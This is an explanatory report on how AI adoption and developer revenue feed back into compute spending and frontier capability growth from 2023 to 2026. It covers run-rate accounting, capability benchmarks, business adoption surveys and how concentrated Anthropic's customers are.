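# Feedback from AI Adoption and Revenue to the Pace of Frontier Capability Growth

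## What is the feedback from adoption and revenue to capability?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training takes enormous amounts of computing power ("compute"), which is expensive. Part of the money comes from customers who pay for the developer's existing models, and much of the rest comes from investors and lenders who expect those payments to grow. Sales of one model therefore help to pay for the next, and weak sales might shrink the budget and slow the next advance in capability.

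Forecasts of AI progress often rest on this feedback. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, projects that the present exponential growth of compute will continue to 2030 "as long as investment keeps growing". That investment depends at least partly on whether customers buy AI products.

### The loop, link by link

You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, call it the compute feedback loop: better models earn more revenue, the revenue buys more compute, and the compute goes into making better models. OpenAI's chief financial officer describes the same circuit as a flywheel (Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). With the intermediate steps filled in, it runs like this:

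1. A developer trains a better model and builds it into something useful, such as a chatbot, a coding agent or an interface that other firms' software can call.
2. People and firms adopt the product.
3. They pay for it, through subscriptions or charges for use, or indirectly by looking at advertisements.
4. Those payments, and the hopes they raise about later payments, attract capital from investors and lenders.
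5. The developer spends its customers' money and the new capital on compute.
6. Its researchers use the compute to run experiments and train the next model.

The feedback loop is hard to study because outsiders decide whether to invest based partly on their hopes for the future. Users, payments and chips can be counted, at least in principle, but an investor's belief about sales in 2030 shows up only in a share price or the terms of a loan.

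More compute can also bring in more revenue without a new model, because a developer needs compute to serve its existing users. Friar writes that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute", and believes that more compute in past years would have brought faster adoption. If so, a chart on which revenue and compute rise together is weak evidence that revenue caused the growth in compute, because some of the causation runs from compute to revenue.

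*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the loop formally. It describes each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in an input. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% more capability brings 1% more revenue, 1% more revenue brings 0.5% more compute, and 1% more compute brings 0.4% more capability. The original 1% gain in capability then leads to a further gain of 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2% after one trip round the loop. Because the elasticities multiply, one weak link can make the whole loop weak even when the others are strong.

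In one version of the model, output means a country's GDP, and in another it means one AI firm's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues regard the firm-level effects as "self-evidently already occurring". They distinguish these economic loops from one in which better models help researchers find better algorithms, which can operate even if the supply of compute is fixed.

### Capability, adoption, revenue and compute

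Capability is what the best models can do. Researchers measure it with benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), the length of the tasks a model can complete, or pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. All of these measures are imperfect. Cunningham and colleagues name two common ones, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the "time horizon" of the evaluation group METR, and say that both have flaws.

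Adoption is how many people and firms use AI, and how heavily. OpenAI reported more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses in September 2026 (Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*). In a company study, people on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month.

Revenue can lag well behind use because many users pay nothing and prices fall. Anthropic's revenue rose with heavier usage in the third quarter of 2026, but price reductions and discounts offset about $600 million of the gain, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

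Companies and journalists usually quote annualised revenue, or run rate, which is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annualised rate of $68 billion, while its sales over the first nine months of the year came to about $33 billion. The run rate equals a year's sales only if revenue stays at that pace for a year.

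Compute can be measured in operations per training run, number of chips, the electrical power that data centres can draw, or dollars. These measures can also grow at different rates, since newer chips do more operations for the same money or power.

The four quantities need not grow in step. You and Bye separate progress (better models) from diffusion (more people taking up existing models). They think that if model progress stopped tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while through diffusion alone. Capability can also grow faster than revenue. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI research, from broad ones, which are worth money across the economy, and a developer might improve the narrow kind quickly without having much more to sell. Compute can also get out of step with usage, because developers commit to it years in advance. "At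 times, capacity leads usage," Friar writes, and at other times usage leads capacity.

### Whose compute, and what for

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI are mostly chips, data centres and power supply. The industry's capex is not the same as the budget for frontier research, though news reports often treat it that way. Much of it belongs to hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rent computing capacity to others. Anthropic relies heavily on such capacity, so the same chip can be an asset for Amazon and a running cost for Anthropic, and adding Amazon's capex to Anthropic's running costs would count it twice. Not all the new capacity goes to frontier developers, either. Epoch AI has estimated that the five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total.

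A developer's most important compute division is between research and serving. Serving compute (also called inference) runs existing models for users, so the need for it rises with use. Research compute goes into experiments and training future models. Final training runs may be a small part of research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that they used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Running a model can also count as research when its user is an AI agent working for the developer's own scientists.

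Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic had $9.7 billion of research computing and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.4 billion for serving customers. This split matters for the feedback because a developer that spends mostly on research has to find the money before the resulting model has earned anything, whereas one whose compute mostly serves customers could cut much of its cost as demand fell.

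Training and serving compete for computing capacity, but they also help each other. A developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, and Epoch AI notes that a better-trained model can produce the same output with less serving compute. A slump in usage might free some chips for experiments in the short run, if the developer has already contracted to pay for them. The swap would be imperfect because training a frontier model and running a fast agent place different demands on the hardware.

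### Where the money comes from

Customers react fastest. Roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by consumption, and much of its revenue carries no long-term commitment, so customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. When they do, revenue falls immediately. The compute bills do not shrink to match. Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of what it has promised its cloud suppliers regardless of how much its customers use.

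Shareholders pay for a claim on profits that may be many years away, so a poor quarter matters to them only as far as it changes what they expect in those years. Nolan reported on November 2, 2026 that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had slowed from about 144% to about 47%. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion later that month in the largest initial public offering on record. A company also keeps the money from a share sale, so weak revenue threatens its next share sale but not the money it has already raised. If shareholders lose confidence at the same time, the company may be unable to sell more shares, even if investors' money had seemed limitless.

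Lenders see things differently because they gain nothing extra if AI succeeds beyond all expectations but can lose their money if the borrower fails. Their reaction has begun to matter more as AI firms borrow more. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), forecasts that firms will move from funding AI out of operating cash flow to funding it with debt. The Bank of England puts the AI-related bonds of the hyperscalers alone at more than $305 billion for 2026, over twice the previous year's amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Eren's *Building AI on credit* (2026) points out that a growing share of the borrowing is off the companies' balance sheets. Some of it is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and other non-bank lenders, and BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure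 boom* warns that the appetite for such lending can swing with the economic cycle. Debt repayments also take a larger share of income when sales are weak, because the repayments stay the same.

A parent company's profits are the source of funding least exposed to weak AI sales. Google DeepMind can draw on a parent that earns most of its money elsewhere, and poor sales of AI products leave that income intact. But poor sales do affect the judgement of the parent's managers, who have other uses for the same chips, and the patience of its shareholders.

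Suppliers form a fifth group, which overlaps with the others. A chipmaker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer, and the developer commits to buying chips or computing from it. Quartz (2026), summarising the BIS's annual report, notes that the terms of these "circular" deals are often poorly disclosed. Such a supplier has a motive to keep supporting a struggling developer, but if the developer fails, the supplier loses both an investment and a buyer. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) cautions that circular financing also makes the underlying demand hard to gauge.

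### Three positions

On one view, revenue limits the pace of capability growth because investors and lenders pay for chips in the belief that customers will eventually pay them back, and they will stop if sales fall short. The BIS bulletin leans this way, arguing that the boom can last only if AI firms meet high earnings expectations.

Others think expected revenue can sustain investment for a long time. Epoch AI argues that spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the largest models of 2030 could make sense if AI can automate significant tasks in the economy. Such spending would be a bet on later earnings and would not require equal present sales. This dispute, too, is about how closely investment depends on current revenue.

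The remaining position is that better algorithms, increasingly found with AI's own help, may raise capability without a matching rise in compute. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a "software feedback loop" that needs no growth in physical inputs. If they are right, a budget cut would slow progress by less than the size of the cut suggests.

### What throttling would look like in data

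Throttling here means that weak adoption or revenue slows capability growth by shrinking budgets. If this happens, sales should first fall short of what investors and lenders expected. Research compute should then shrink or grow more slowly than planned, and capability gains should slow after a delay. Other patterns would suggest something other than throttling.

| Sales | Research budgets | Capability gains | Likeliest reading |
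|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Fall | Slow down afterwards | Throttling |
| Weak | Hold up | Continue | Expectations or reserves are covering the gap |
| Weak | Fall | Continue | Algorithms or automated research are making up for lost compute |
| Strong | Hold up | Slow down | A cause outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips or ideas |

"Weak" has to mean weak relative to expectations. Anthropic's 47% growth in a quarter was a sharp slowdown, but four such quarters in a row would still multiply revenue more than fourfold. Nolan reports that operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in that quarter, so the episode does not yet show weak growth leading to a cut in spending.

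The order of events matters because weak sales can be the result of a disappointing model rather than the cause of one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, blames part of the slow quarter on a period when the practical quality of Anthropic's models slipped relative to its rivals'. It also matters whether customers stopped buying AI or switched suppliers. If they moved to OpenAI, Anthropic's budget may shrink without any loss to the frontier as a whole, which is a good reason to add the two companies' revenues together, as You and Bye do.

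Budgets may also fall abruptly. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* reports on a model by BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul in which firms racing for a few dominant positions commit too much, so a revenue disappointment can turn the boom into a bust. If so, there might be little sign of trouble in the spending data until quite late.

The last step, slower capability growth, is the hardest to attribute to funding. Epoch AI lists several credible reasons for a break in the trend besides a change in investor sentiment, including tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and automated research, which would push capability up. A budget squeeze and a burst of automated research could happen in the same year, and capability might then grow faster than before but more slowly than it would have without the squeeze.

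## How closely have capability, adoption and revenue moved together since 2023?

Capability, adoption and revenue have all risen every year since 2023, along with compute, but at very different speeds. OpenAI's revenue and the power of its data centres have grown at almost the same rate. Benchmark scores stayed nearly flat for more than a year and then climbed steeply. ChatGPT's audience grew fastest between mid-2024 and late 2025, then slowed just as revenue began to rise sharply.

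### The record

Two measures of capability go back to 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. METR's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. For adoption, the US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, and OpenAI occasionally announces how many people use ChatGPT in a week.

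The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, as calculated by You and Bye, tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 to reach $30 billion, and stood at $105 billion in August 2026. By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion and OpenAI's was near $50 billion. OpenAI has also disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rented at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts those figures into the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip the industry usually uses as a unit of compute.

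| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: best ECI score | 126 (GPT-4, March) | 143 (o1, December) | 155 (GPT-5.2 Pro, December) | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, November) |
| Capability: METR time horizon | about 4 minutes (GPT-4) | – | about 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | about a working week (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Adoption: US firms using AI | 3.7% (September) | about 6% (September) | about 10%; 17.3% after a change of question (November) | 24.6% (early October, new question) |
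| Adoption: weekly ChatGPT users | 100 million (November) | 200 million (August) | 800 million (October) | over 1 billion (August) |
| Revenue: OpenAI and Anthropic, annualised | about $2 billion | about $7 billion | $30 billion | $105 billion (August); about $131 billion (October) |
| Compute: OpenAI's power, year-end | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | 5–6 GW (outside forecasts) |

The revenue figures for 2023 and 2024 come from working the growth multiples back from $30 billion, so they are approximate.

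OpenAI's revenue and power have the steadiest relationship. Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion a year later. Subtracting that from the two companies' combined total leaves OpenAI with roughly $6 billion and then $21 billion, or about $10 billion per gigawatt at the end of 2024 and $11 billion at the end of 2025. If OpenAI has 5 or 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, revenue of $50 billion would be $8 billion to $10 billion per gigawatt.

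Capability has tracked revenue less closely. The best ECI score rose 17 points in 2024, 12 points in 2025 and 19 points in roughly the first ten months of 2026. Revenue grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, while ECI gains slowed. There is no agreed way to convert ECI points into dollars, and a given number of points might be worth far more at one level than at another.

User numbers have also diverged from revenue. OpenAI's user count doubled in the nine months to August 2024, according to figures that Willison (2024) collected, and quadrupled in the next fourteen months. The Keyword reported 800 million users in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026, and CTV News reported a billion in August, a rise of about a quarter in ten months. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion sooner, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). OpenAI's revenue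 roughly tripled in the year to August 2026.

### How far to trust the capability figures

Epoch AI fits two straight lines to the ECI record. The best models without a reasoning feature improved by about 6 points a year up to early 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024 and have improved by about 14 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the score of around 168 expected for a new record on the reasoning trend. The score is at the top of the trend's 90% range, and they caution that it is one data point.

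The index is less precise than its decimals suggest. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130, a range that includes the scores of most models that set records in the following fifteen months.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures and found it on three, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, which are easy to train on because a computer can check the answers. Progress on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, had stayed linear. Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of data on that test from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break in the trend with confidence. Still, if the acceleration is mostly in code, which is also where the recent revenue is, an index of general capability would understate how closely capability and revenue are related.

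METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the agent's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

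By early 2026 the models could complete nearly all the test tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that its readings above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20 it published a refreshed assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks, that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is consistent with the earlier readings, since going from 5 hours to 40 takes three doublings.

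Equal doublings of the time horizon need not mean equal progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises smoothly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes was in the easier range, so a chart of time horizons exaggerates the early gains relative to the later ones.

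Customers also pay for work that is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, revenue should trail the benchmarks, because firms pay for what models can do in practice.

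All these figures are for models that outsiders can test. Developers' best unreleased systems may be more capable, but it's hard to say by how much. METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Who counts as an adopter

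The Census Bureau's survey is the best-known series on business adoption, but a change in its question created a break in the data. From September 2023 the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, and the share jumped to about 18%. Poleg's *Firms using AI* therefore shows the two wordings as separate lines.

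Because the survey question changed, growth has to be measured separately for the old and new questions. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption on the old question rose 68% in the year to September 2025, which implies an adoption rate of about 6% a year earlier. On the new question, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 17.3% for early November 2025 and 24.6% for the survey that ended on October 4, 2026, a rise of about 42% in eleven months.

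Small fluctuations in the survey have misled people before. In September 2025, shortly before frontier revenue began its fastest growth on record, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data that appeared to show large companies cutting back on AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart with data to October 2026 and found that use had risen steadily among firms of every size since the Census Bureau introduced the new question, reaching 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees.

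Firms' plans have been a better guide to adoption. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found actual adoption in line with that by the end of June. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the expected share at 20% to 23% in surveys from December to May, a little below what the Bureau recorded that autumn.

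Other estimates of AI adoption range from 18% to 69%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Allen cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses data from the payments company Ramp and finds that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI.

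These figures differ mainly because they count different things. The main Census figure gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, and Ramp's data cover only the firms that use its services. None of the surveys measures how much a firm spends on AI, which is what matters to a developer's budget. The executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The 69% figure is therefore compatible with very modest spending on AI.

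Weekly ChatGPT users are an even looser guide to revenue, since most of them use the free service. OpenAI now earns some advertising revenue from them. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* announced that ads had reached a run rate of $1 billion within 200 days of launch. That is only about 2% of the company's revenue. A weekly count also doesn't capture heavier use by the same people. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

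### Gross, net and annualised

News outlets reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion in September 2026 and $50 billion in October. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that both figures describe the same sales under different accounting.

Anthropic and OpenAI record some sales through cloud companies differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, and the provider passes on $60. Anthropic records revenue of $100 and an expense of $40. OpenAI records revenue of $60 for certain partner sales. Either way, the AI company is left with $60. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, under which the choice depends on how the company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the relationship with the customer. Investors wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, so OpenAI gave them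 a "grossed-up" figure calculated with Anthropic's method, and that figure reached the press.

A chart that mixed the two methods could therefore put OpenAI at a little over $40 billion in August, $70 billion in September and $50 billion in October, falsely suggesting a sharp rise and fall. The choice of method also greatly affects the comparison between the two companies. Anthropic's $81 billion is 1.6 times OpenAI's $50 billion, but less than 1.2 times the comparable $70 billion. The combined total of $131 billion mixes the two methods, as does the $105 billion for August, so the growth between them is more reliable than either total.

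Gross revenue is closer to what customers are willing to pay for AI, and net revenue is closer to what the developer can spend on its next model, so the better measure depends on which link in the feedback loop is being studied. Compute estimates also depend on what is counted. Epoch AI estimates that the computing Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's cloud customers would add about 25% to OpenAI's total, with a similar addition for Anthropic, but leaves both out of its main estimates. Anthropic counts the full value of its cloud sales as revenue, so leaving out the compute behind them makes its revenue per unit of compute look too high compared with OpenAI's.

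A run rate can also overstate a fast-growing company's revenue over a full quarter. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and the quarterly growth rates of 47% and 144% that Nolan reported imply first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion, or $19 billion annualised. The $30 billion figure was based on the final weeks of the quarter, when sales were far higher than in January.

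A run rate based on a single month can also mislead because months differ in length. Much of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, and March has 31 days to February's 28, so the run rate from constant daily usage would be 11% higher in March than in February.

Run rates show a slowdown sooner than quarterly accounts do. Anthropic's run rate rose about 25% in three months, from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October. At that pace it would multiply by 2.4 in a year, whereas the two companies' combined run rate was growing more than sixfold a year from January to August. Anthropic's third-quarter growth was higher, at 47%, because that figure compares the average of July to September with the average of April to June, so it includes much of the spring's growth.

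### Does revenue rise in steps?

You and Bye suggest that revenue jumps when models cross a threshold of usefulness. GPT-3, the model before ChatGPT, brought in tens of millions of dollars a year at most. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's annualised revenue more than tenfold to $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. The next jump came with coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. They date this threshold to around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the following quarter.

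The ECI does not show that second jump. Opus 4.5 scored 150, the same as GPT-5 three months earlier and below the 153 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind had released six days before Opus 4.5. METR's measure reflected the jump better, as Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon of any model METR had tested by January 2026. Customers seem to have been paying for the ability to complete long programming jobs, which an average over many benchmarks can easily miss.

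The ECI's first big jump is no better a predictor of revenue growth. The best score rose from 130 to 143 between June and December 2024, with the arrival of OpenAI's first reasoning models, but that was the year when revenue grew most slowly. It is plausible that the jump raised revenue later, since the coding agents of 2025 are also reasoning models. But if we choose the delay after the fact, we can match almost any rise in revenue to some earlier model, and there have been only two clear jumps in revenue to match.

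### Progress or diffusion?

Many technologies spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills. You and Bye ask whether frontier AI is on one such curve or a series of them stacked on top of each other. If it's on one curve, revenue growth since 2023 is mostly diffusion and will fade within a few years, however much the models improve. If each new level of capability starts its own curve, revenue can keep growing quickly as long as the models keep improving. The feedback loop is much stronger in the second case, but a stall in capability would also eventually stop revenue growth.

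The best evidence for diffusion comes from the period between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, when the best ECI score rose by only four points, less than the margin of error on GPT-4's own score. ChatGPT's audience still doubled between November 2023 and August 2024. Products improved in ways that benchmarks don't capture, which may explain some of the growth, but a large part of it must have come from people discovering what models of roughly GPT-4's level could do.

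Cheaper models can bring in new uses with no advance at the frontier, though revenue then grows less than use. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, in July 2024. The volume of text that other firms' software sent through OpenAI's models doubled within about five weeks, according to company statements in Willison's 2024 post. Better models can't explain that increase, because GPT-4o mini's ECI score of 127 is about the same as GPT-4's. But a price cut isn't quite diffusion either if it comes from better methods of building small models. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history.

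Since late 2025 the evidence has leaned more towards progress in capability as the explanation for revenue growth. The share of US firms using AI rose by a factor of 1.4 in eleven months, and ChatGPT's weekly users rose by a factor of about 1.25, while combined revenue more than quadrupled in ten months. The figures cover different customers because much of the revenue comes from outside the US, but by a rough calculation, revenue per adopter must have tripled. New adopters therefore can't account for most of the revenue growth.

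They also don't show why existing adopters spent more. A firm that gives a coding agent to its ten best engineers, and six months later to all 500, uses AI more even if the model hasn't changed. This kind of diffusion within firms can continue for some time, since executives who use AI for 1.5 hours a week have plenty of room to use it more. Separating the effect of diffusion from that of better models would require data on the same customers' spending before and after a new model, ideally alongside customers who kept the old one. Only the developers have such data.

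You and Bye point out that frontier AI revenue is about one-thousandth of the world economy. If it kept tripling every year, it would match the size of the present world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI will have transformed the economy. They also think that if benchmark scores and revenue both keep rising quickly and the combined revenue run rate passes $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if capability stops improving at that point. Reaching $300 billion by then would require the run rate to triple again from its August 2026 level.

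### What the common trend hides

OpenAI's steady ratio of about $10 billion in revenue per gigawatt doesn't show that revenue pays for compute, because any two quantities that triple every year stay in a fixed ratio even if they are unrelated. OpenAI's power grew about threefold in both 2024 and 2025, while its revenue grew about threefold and then three-and-a-half-fold. Evidence about cause has to come from years when one of them departs from its trend, and OpenAI's figures contain hardly any such years.

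Current revenue was too small to fund all the spending on compute. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If its revenue run rate climbed smoothly from $6 billion to $21 billion over the year, its sales were only about $12 billion. Even if OpenAI had spent all of that on computing, it would have needed about $4 billion from other sources.

The order of events is limited evidence of whether revenue drives compute or compute drives revenue. Shops stock up in November for the sales they expect in December, and a developer that signs for a data centre two years ahead of its customers might likewise be responding to expected revenue. Or the new capacity might bring in the customers, as Friar believes. An impressive model might also both attract subscribers and persuade investors to pay for chips, in which case revenue and compute would rise together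 without either causing the other.

Outside OpenAI, computing capacity and revenue haven't always grown together. Bogaart and colleagues report that the rate at which the world adds AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Frontier revenue growth sped up over the same period. This was possible because OpenAI and Anthropic were taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies together had 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production.

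Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026, and names Anthropic and OpenAI as the likeliest cause. Prices tend to rise like that when demand exceeds supply, so for at least part of 2026 a shortage of compute was probably limiting revenue, rather than the reverse.

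## Can a few heavy users pay for the frontier?

Most of the revenue that frontier developers added in 2026 came from higher spending per adopter. If a few thousand companies can supply that kind of growth on their own, frontier developers may not need the rest of the economy to use AI seriously, at least for a while.

### How adoption and revenue come apart

A developer's revenue from usage is the product of four numbers:

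revenue = users × use per user × price × developer's share of the sale

Developers measure use in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word, and quote prices per million tokens. The developer's share is the fraction of customers' AI spending that reaches a frontier developer. The rest goes to cloud marketplaces, companies that build products with the models, and suppliers of rival models.

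Here is an invented market with two possible futures, one in which adoption doubles and one in which it stalls:

| Per month | Start | Adoption doubles | Adoption stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| Tokens per user | 10 million | 8 million | 30 million |
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $3 | $5 |
| Share reaching frontier developers | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Frontier revenue | $40 million | $28.8 million | $120 million |

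When adoption doubles, total use rises only 60% because the newcomers use AI less than the first million users do. But frontier revenue falls 28% because competition lowers the price and some customers move to cheaper models from other companies.

Revenue can triple after adoption stalls, even if nine in ten users keep using the same amount. This happens if the remaining tenth start handing whole jobs to a coding agent and each go from 10 million to 210 million tokens a month.

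Consumer use looks more like the first future. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, and it estimates the US consumer surplus at $172 billion a year by early 2026. Consumer surplus is the most people would pay for something minus what they do pay, so developers receive none of that sum. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $30 billion a year worldwide at the start of 2026.

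Anthropic looks more like the second. In the spring of 2026, business customers supplied about 80% of its revenue and about 40% of OpenAI's, according to *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* in the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha. By October Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI, although OpenAI had far more users.

The four numbers also affect one another. A price cut normally encourages use, but revenue rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Flat-rate subscriptions, which supplied 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, don't fit the formula because a subscriber who doubles their use within the plan's limits costs the developer more but pays the same.

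### Who pays

Anthropic's prospectus has the most detailed figures on concentration. About 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. They accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers accounted for the other 26%, or roughly $230 each.

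Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $8.3 billion, nearly twice what all its customers paid in 2025.

Anthropic's dependence on its largest customers has been falling, though. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting about the prospectus before Anthropic published it. Its top five customers supplied 21% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from roughly 29% in the first half of the year.

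A large customer can also represent many users. In August 2025, VentureBeat reported that two coding products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for about $1.2 billion of the $4 billion a year that Anthropic was then earning. Both provide many programmers with tools built on other companies' models. The risk to Anthropic was still concentrated, because Cursor could move all of its programmers to a different model with one purchasing decision.

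Coding probably brings in a large share of Anthropic's revenue, but the public figures are indirect. Anthropic (2025) announced that Claude Code, its coding agent, was earning over $500 million a year by that September. Adding revenue from Cursor and Copilot brings the total to about a third of the company's revenue at the time, not counting programmers who bought tokens directly. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts Claude Code at $2.5 billion a year and Anthropic's share of the enterprise coding market at 54%, which is different from the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from coding. The 54% appears to come from a November 2025 survey of 495 US decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes as an interested party.

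Among users on Anthropic's enterprise plan in the third quarter of 2026, those who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much, according to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026).

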